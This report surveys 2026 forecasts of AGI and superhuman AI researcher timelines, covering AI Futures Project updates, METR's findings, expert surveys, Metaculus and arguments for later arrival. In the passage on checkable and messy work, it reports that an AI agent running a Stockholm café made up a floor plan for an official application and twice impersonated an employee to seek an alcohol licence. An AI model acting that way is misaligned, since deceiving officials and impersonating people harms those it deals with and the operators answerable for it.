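The group's dates first moved later. In January 2026, as HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports, Kokotajlo's team expected autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034, and he wrote that things were going somewhat more slowly than in *AI 2027*. The dates have moved earlier in each update since:

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
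|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the April change. METR had revised its task suite, new models had kept up the fast pace, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he cut the 80% horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one, which was a change of opinion rather than a measurement. At a steady four months per doubling, that cut alone moves his date six months earlier, about a third of the total change.

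These forecasters are also unsure about their median dates. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Halstead's range ran from January 2027 to January 2050, and Kokotajlo's from January 2027 to April 2030. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so a pause or new regulation would make the dates later.

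### The update of November 2026

The bottom row of the table is for a harder milestone than the others, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a SAR arrives roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They all expect this in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only an even chance of happening before 2029. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi in *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

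The date for AGI is less settled. The group treats AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as AGI, and calls it TED-AI. The authors' estimates of the chance that it arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so at least one of them thinks it will probably come later.

METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single reason for the change. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is also what you get by applying METR's 80% share to its measured ratio of 1.9. They then estimated the SAR date in several ways:

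| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| Recent growth in research taste continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's figures on how much R&D Claude leads continue their trend | late 2027 |
| Each point on the capabilities index keeps adding more uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model, if software alone can drive runaway progress | some time in 2027 |
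| Full model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate, Anthropic's ratings of its own work or its staff's impressions, so they could all be wrong together. The results also depend on the choice of curve. A straight line through Claude's share in February 2026 (about 1%) and August 2026 (26%) reaches 90% around November 2027, while an S-shaped logistic curve reaches it around February 2027.

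The February 2027 date in the table deserves the least trust. In a typical run of the full model that matches METR's estimate, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. TasteVal gives that some support, but Kirgis and colleagues' two failed research projects and the accounts of OpenAI's researchers count against it. The dates were later when Lifland and colleagues kept only the runs in which the speed-up had also been 1.2-fold in May.

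Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. To raise a 4% chance to 50%, new evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's full report may contain evidence that strong, but outsiders have seen only the redacted version. A forecaster could also argue that the old model was never trustworthy enough for its 4% estimate to matter. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model and reached no firm conclusion.

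Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, also expects rapid progress but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to a report that mostly confirmed what the companies had been saying.

### Greenblatt's and Cotra's forecasts

Greenblatt and Cotra use a milestone called parity, which Cotra defined. A field reaches parity when dismissing all its human workers would do less damage than going back to the AI of 2020. Human workers may still add value at that point.

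In spring 2026 Greenblatt gave a 30% chance that AI R&D would reach parity by the end of 2028, with a median of early 2031. He gave a 26% chance of full automation by the same date, meaning that dismissing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. Cotra's median was early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in everything that goes into producing AI, including mining, manufacturing and construction. Greenblatt's median for a milestone similar to the latter, but which also includes winning wars, was late 2034.

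Greenblatt's median date for AI that dominates top experts was about three and a half years after his median for AI R&D parity, but he expected the step between them to take only about 1.75 years if parity came before 2035. The gap between the medians is longer because each stage has some chance of taking very long, which pushes the median of the total later than the sum of the separate medians. If parity came in 2028, he would therefore expect AI that dominates top experts to follow much sooner than his published dates suggest.

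Greenblatt and Cotra both responded to METR's November findings. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Greenblatt had expected much less speed-up in 2026 and now says he was seriously wrong. He says the report makes him think superintelligence within one to two years is much more likely. Buck Shlegeris, his colleague at Redwood Research, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. Thezvi quotes Cotra, whose colleagues wrote the report, as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but she didn't give a new AGI date with that remark. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed the threshold.

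How much weight to give them depends on whether the doubling is real. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, he estimates that progress is only 1.4 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have sped progress up by a factor of about 1.3, at the top of Greenblatt's original range of 1.15 to 1.3. Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores are only the part Anthropic let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked part of the argument against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the results convinced him.

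### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In February 2026, the *AI 2027* team graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). The team found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that the qualitative predictions were mostly on schedule.

The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. It slightly underestimated OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the team's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

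At 65% of the scenario's pace, the step from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than taking place within 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would shift this period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July the measured pace had risen to about 75%, and their August update gave a range of 70 to 90%. In November, they judged that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, it had been one of the scenario's worst overestimates. Part of that change may be real, but METR's method also differs from the team's earlier rough estimates.

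Other forecasts underestimated progress. In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. This soon looked too low, and within weeks she was guessing over 100 hours. She also gave a 10% chance that AI R&D would be fully automated by the end of the year. A few other forecasters told her that this seemed a bit high, but after Opus 4.6 she again thought it about right. With a few weeks left, there is no sign that it has happened, which is consistent with a 10% forecast. In late 2025, Redwood Research argued that Anthropic's dates were too early and extrapolated METR's trend to 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80% by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had reached both by May.

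Forecasters in 2025 and early 2026 tended to predict too little progress on METR's tasks, while *AI 2027* predicted too much on most other measures. Progress on well-specified programming has been the easiest part of the argument to underestimate, and it provides the least evidence about research judgment or other professions.

### Predictions by the heads of AI companies

Leaders of AI companies know about unreleased models, but they also have an incentive to impress investors. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 30% chance that a system able to train a better successor without human involvement would exist by 2027, and a 60% chance by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) lists some of his evidence. In an Anthropic test of speeding up a small training program, models went from a 2.9-fold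 speed-up to a 52-fold one in 11 months, while a person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. But on a benchmark of fine-tuning models, the best systems scored half as well as people. Clark has since moved his date from 2028 to 2027, citing TasteVal and AI's recent results in mathematics.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said when he described the goal that the company might totally fail to reach it.

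Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made the most testable predictions. In 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code at some point between June and September that year, and might be writing essentially all of it by about March 2026. Redwood Research judged that the first prediction had not come true. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude wrote "over 80%" of its merged code, and few companies use agents as heavily. Amodei was right about the direction but at least eight months too early.

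In January 2026 Amodei said that models might do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do within 6 to 12 months, or by January 2027 at the latest. "Most" is already true at Anthropic if the work means typing code, but it's much harder to defend for the whole job. Anthropic's engineers still direct and review Claude's work, and in October OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks on their own. Because he said "might", a miss wouldn't strictly prove him wrong, but employers and students making decisions about programming could reasonably have taken him to mean more than a remote possibility.

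The deadline for his prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 hasn't passed yet either. To test the prediction early, Redwood Research worked out which milestones AI should reach beforehand if it were on track. By June 2026, AI should have succeeded at most engineering tasks that take an employee two weeks. By September, it should have succeeded at most of those that take many months, and engineers should have been working about five times as fast. OpenAI's October figures are far below that, though they cover a different company and a different mix of tasks. Redwood itself expected that in early 2027 engineers would work about twice as fast and agents would usually complete a full day's task. It proposes counting Anthropic's prediction as false if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs.

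## Forecasts of later AGI and the reasons given

The typical expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives AGI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving by 2039, and so wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's prediction fails in July 2027. Most large surveys give later dates than the AI Futures Project does. The gap comes partly from what the surveys ask and partly from a real disagreement about what AI still lacks.

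### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The panel consists of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. The institute puts the same questions to superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events, and to members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely it is that more than half of the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It then asked when this would happen, assuming it does. To count as AGI here, an AI must outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

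The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will be developed and, assuming it is, estimated that it will arrive in 2050. Experts put a 25% probability on 2039 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

It is easy to misread 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The date ignores the 20% chance that the panel won't agree before 2100. To put that chance back in, multiply:

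chance by year y = 0.8 × (chance by year y, if it happens before 2100)

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance passes 50% in about 2057. The calculation is rough because the two medians may come from different people.

The wording could also make the dates too late. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, followed by ten years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with a similar question in an earlier wave, which asked what share of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as best describing progress by the end of 2030. It later revised its report and the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected to how it had presented the answers. A panelist who expects 30% of colleagues to choose "rapid" doesn't necessarily think that rapid progress has a 30% chance.

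Panelists who give late dates for AGI may still expect much from AI before then. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI will rank at least as high as agriculture among the technologies that changed the world.

### Metaculus and AI Impacts

In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general system, the one that also has to direct a robot. Older readings come from copies of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and from a page that Longterm Wiki saved:

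| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| February 2026 | | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

In December 2024 forecasters thought weakly general AI was two years away, and 18 months later they thought it was still two years away. Their uncertainty was also wide. In June 2026, the middle half of the probability on Metaculus fell between November 2026 and March 2032. Some of the delay may have little to do with AI's abilities, since someone has to test the same system on both a Turing test and an old video game and publish the results.

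AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the years by which respondents thought this had an even chance of happening:

| Survey | Year with even odds |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2047 |
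| December 2024 | 2042 |

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that the questions hardly changed across the first three rounds, so the wording is unlikely to explain the large shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023.

Forecasts within a single round depend heavily on how the question is worded, though. In the latest round, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave 2042 as the date when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 as the date when machines could take over every occupation. Quoting only 2042 as the researchers' view leaves out the much later date they gave for occupations. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation too, and AI Impacts isn't sure why the two answers are 56 years apart. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*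 reports a 69-year gap in the 2023 round, with answers of 2047 and 2116.

It is also unclear whom the survey represents. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues; 10% replied, and it analysed 1,580 responses. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts suspects that it reached too few people at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Including more of them would probably have made the forecast date earlier. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than company staff. Company staff may know more because they see unreleased models,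 but people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take such jobs.

The answers were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and they predate nearly all of the coding agents in this report. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports a newer but much smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said it already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. That puts the median around 2030, for a definition of AGI that is much easier to meet than the institute's.

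### Checkable work and messy work

Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, expects AGI fairly soon. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he thinks the best case against early AGI is that reinforcement learning needs quick feedback on each attempt, which most jobs don't provide. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same point in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (80000_Hours, 2026), saying that an AI that learned to run a café this way would have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones first.

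Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses, has one running a real café in Stockholm. The agent, Mona, found an electricity supplier, hired two baristas and manages them over Slack. It also ordered 120 eggs for a café that has no way to cook them, made up a floor plan for an official application, and twice impersonated an employee to try to get an alcohol licence. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés run by people fail too, so mistakes like the egg order are probably better evidence of the agent's limits than the falling balance.

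But AI's skill has spread well beyond programming. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of well-defined office tasks from 44 professions, the best models beat human professionals about 40% of the time in September 2025. By mid-2026, judges preferred the human's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, although by then the judges were AI models. On AA-Briefcase, which simulates a month of office work with thousands of disorganised files and conflicting demands, Fable fully completed only about 3% of the tasks. So how well AI does a task seems to depend less on whether it involves programming than on whether somebody has already defined the work.

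The best reply is that AI is getting better at messy work too. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine, the best models' results rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000 in a year. The benchmark's developers think a good human player would make over $60,000. At the past year's growth rate, models would reach that level in about nine months. However, the winning strategy is odd, since it involves negotiating suppliers' prices down to almost nothing and selling only high-margin items, and some newer models do worse because their developers trained them to behave more ethically. Wiblin concludes that nobody can yet tell whether AI is improving faster at clean tasks or at messy ones. METR's judgment tasks don't settle the question either.

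### Learning on the job

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and programmer, said in October 2025 that AI agents were "slop" and would take another decade to work properly. One of his reasons was that a model doesn't keep learning after its training ends. It starts each job with the same abilities and whatever notes the software running it provides, whereas a new employee stops making most of their early mistakes after a few months.

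Two months later, after trying newer agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin treats this as a complete reversal, but the remark he quotes is about programming, and Karpathy could believe it and still think AGI is ten years away.

The reversal weakens the argument from continual learning because, as far as Wiblin can tell, nobody had made any progress on continual learning in those two months. Models had become reliable enough that handing over a well-specified task was quicker than doing it oneself. Notes can replace some of what an employee remembers, and a thousand copies of an agent can share what each finds out.

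Notes work less well for knowledge that nobody thinks to write down, such as which files matter for a change. LoLBench's agents often failed to work this out. Ord adds that some experience can only be gained as time passes. A senior lawyer, for example, has lived through a recession or two, and running more copies of an AI wouldn't let it experience events that haven't happened yet. He thinks even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant graduate, and estimates it would need between six months and 20 years before it could do senior jobs.

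### Whether language models are the wrong design

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models won't lead to human-level intelligence however large they get. In his view, predicting text doesn't give a system the internal model of the world that people use to foresee the results of their actions. Wiblin lists related abilities that language models may lack, such as coping with situations far from the training data, learning from a few examples, and original insight.

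Mathematics offers a partial test of the last one. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry, using a technique from a distant branch of mathematics. Wiblin points out that the model tried possible approaches one at a time until one worked, with no flash of insight that he could see, but he admits that people usually solve such problems the same way. Ord was more impressed by the result, but says that choosing interesting questions and inventing new concepts are higher skills, which AI hasn't shown.

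Language models have kept improving so far, despite years of predictions that they were about to stop. GPT-6 Astra also got around one version of LeCun's objection by writing programs to predict how the guards in a maze would move. A model that can build a simulation when it needs one may not need a built-in one. A sales negotiation is harder to simulate than a maze, but in programming nearly everything an agent works with is text or code that it can run, so LeCun's argument is weaker there than almost anywhere else.

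Even if LeCun is right, AGI could be close. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 66% thought AGI already exists or will within five years, so at least 18% held both views. They may expect the breakthrough soon, perhaps with AI's help.

### Success half the time

According to Wiblin, METR's staff have a rule of thumb that makes Gary Marcus's objection to the 50% standard more precise. Of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always succeeds at about a third, sometimes at another third, and never at the rest. Retrying helps only with the middle group, so even unlimited attempts and a perfect way of spotting failures would raise the success rate from 50% to only about 67%, and someone else would still have to do the remaining third.

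The usual reply to Marcus is that the length of tasks models can complete reliably is growing too, so his standard delays the date without ruling it out. The institute gives Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes (Naam read it as about 4 hours). With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, METR's curve implies that the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes. Reaching a full working day at that success rate would take 6.8 more doublings, which is a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months and four years if it doubles every seven. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has measured a 99% horizon, and the 16-hour figure is a lower bound.

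The answer also depends on reliable horizons growing as fast on real work as on METR's tasks. On real work at OpenAI, they barely changed between March and October. If that continues, Marcus's objection adds a decade or more to the AGI timeline.

### Computing power

Ord expects growth in computing power to slow. AI companies have grown partly by spending more and partly by taking chip production away from phones, games and other products, and neither can continue indefinitely. Wiblin reports that the world's AI computing power is tripling each year, while the number of machines that print advanced chips grows by only 20%. He thinks the industry will be using a huge fraction of all the chips and memory made by 2030.

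Suppose better designs raise the computing power of the chips each machine makes by 50% a year. With 20% more machines each year, total capacity grows 1.8-fold a year, and the rest of the yearly tripling in AI computing power comes from diverting chips to AI. Once no more chips can be diverted, a tenfold increase in computing power takes 3.9 years instead of 2.1.

Better algorithms could make up for some of this, especially if AI helps to find them, but finding them takes experiments, which also need chips. Companies could also spend more on running models. Wiblin cites a Redwood Research analysis of METR's tasks, which found that AI costs about 3% as much as a person for the same work, so a company could spend 30 times as much on an important problem before a person became cheaper. He expects this to give a one-off gain rather than a faster trend.

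The slowdown would come too late to affect the AI Futures Project's dates if those are right, but if they are wrong, a year in the 2030s would bring less progress than a year does now. Several forecasts spread their later probability over many years. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from about three years to more than a hundred.

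### Which disagreements are real

Wiblin reduces the dispute between people who expect superintelligence in 2028 and people who expect it in 15 to 25 years to four questions:

1. How much of a researcher's job does AI have to master before it can improve itself without people?
2. Do current models lack some essential ability that existing training methods can't supply?
3. How much does training on easily checked tasks improve AI at everything else?
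4. If AI did all the research at an AI company, would progress double, or speed up 20-fold, given that the company would have no more chips than before?

More data could settle any of these, and Wiblin thinks the companies may already know more about the third than they have published. Only the second and third have much to do with whether AI can replace programmers. Someone who thinks research will always be short of chips has a good reason to expect AGI late, but that shortage wouldn't help programmers stay better than AI at their work.

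Other differences come from the question. These forecasts all appear under the heading of AGI timelines:

| Source | What has to happen | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | One system passes harder tests and directs a robot | October 2032 |
| Astral Codex Ten | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| Ord | AI could take over the world or at least double the pace of science | 2038 |
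| AI Impacts | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most panelists agree that AI outdoes top-tenth professionals in every desk job | about 2057 |
| AI Impacts | Machines could take over every occupation | 2098 |

Ord complains that people use the same words to forecast very different things, and that they confuse what AI *could* do with what it *will* do. Alexander separates the two, giving even odds that it will take less than ten years to go from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them.

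Different definitions can't explain the widest gap between forecasts, however. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. The institute's experts give about a 20% chance by 2039 for a standard that demands less skill, though it also limits cost and requires the panel's agreement. Those two conditions might account for a few years of the gap.

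### How the slower forecasts have done

Forecasters who expect slower progress have mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at programming. In spring 2026, the institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. METR published a 3.1-hour horizon for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

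The same experts gave AI an even chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, so AI would get there in late 2026 or early 2027 at either of the usual doubling rates. Either the experts expected progress to slow sharply, or they didn't do this calculation.

An earlier wave had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares the experts' forecast for 2026, a score of 14% on a hard programming benchmark, with GPT-5.2's score of 33%. GPT-5.2 was tested on an earlier set of problems, so the gap doesn't clearly show that the forecast was too low, but the institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

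In January, Wiblin's 80,000 Hours episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* explained why forecasters had moved their AGI dates to later years. He now says it may be the worst-timed thing he has ever published. The evidence of 2026 shortened his own timeline by about a year. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who works for the US government, wrote in March that AI was near the 90th percentile of his 2021 expectations, and that there was no longer strong quantitative evidence against transformative AI arriving soon.

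Metaculus is the main exception. Its forecasters were too optimistic about weakly general AI in 2024, and the test they were predicting involves no programming. An average like theirs can also change because different people take part. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) avoids this problem by following individuals with good records, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland. The institute also compared ratings from the same 264 panelists, who assessed AI's likely impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. On a ten-level scale, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of the panelists changed their rating by no more than one level.
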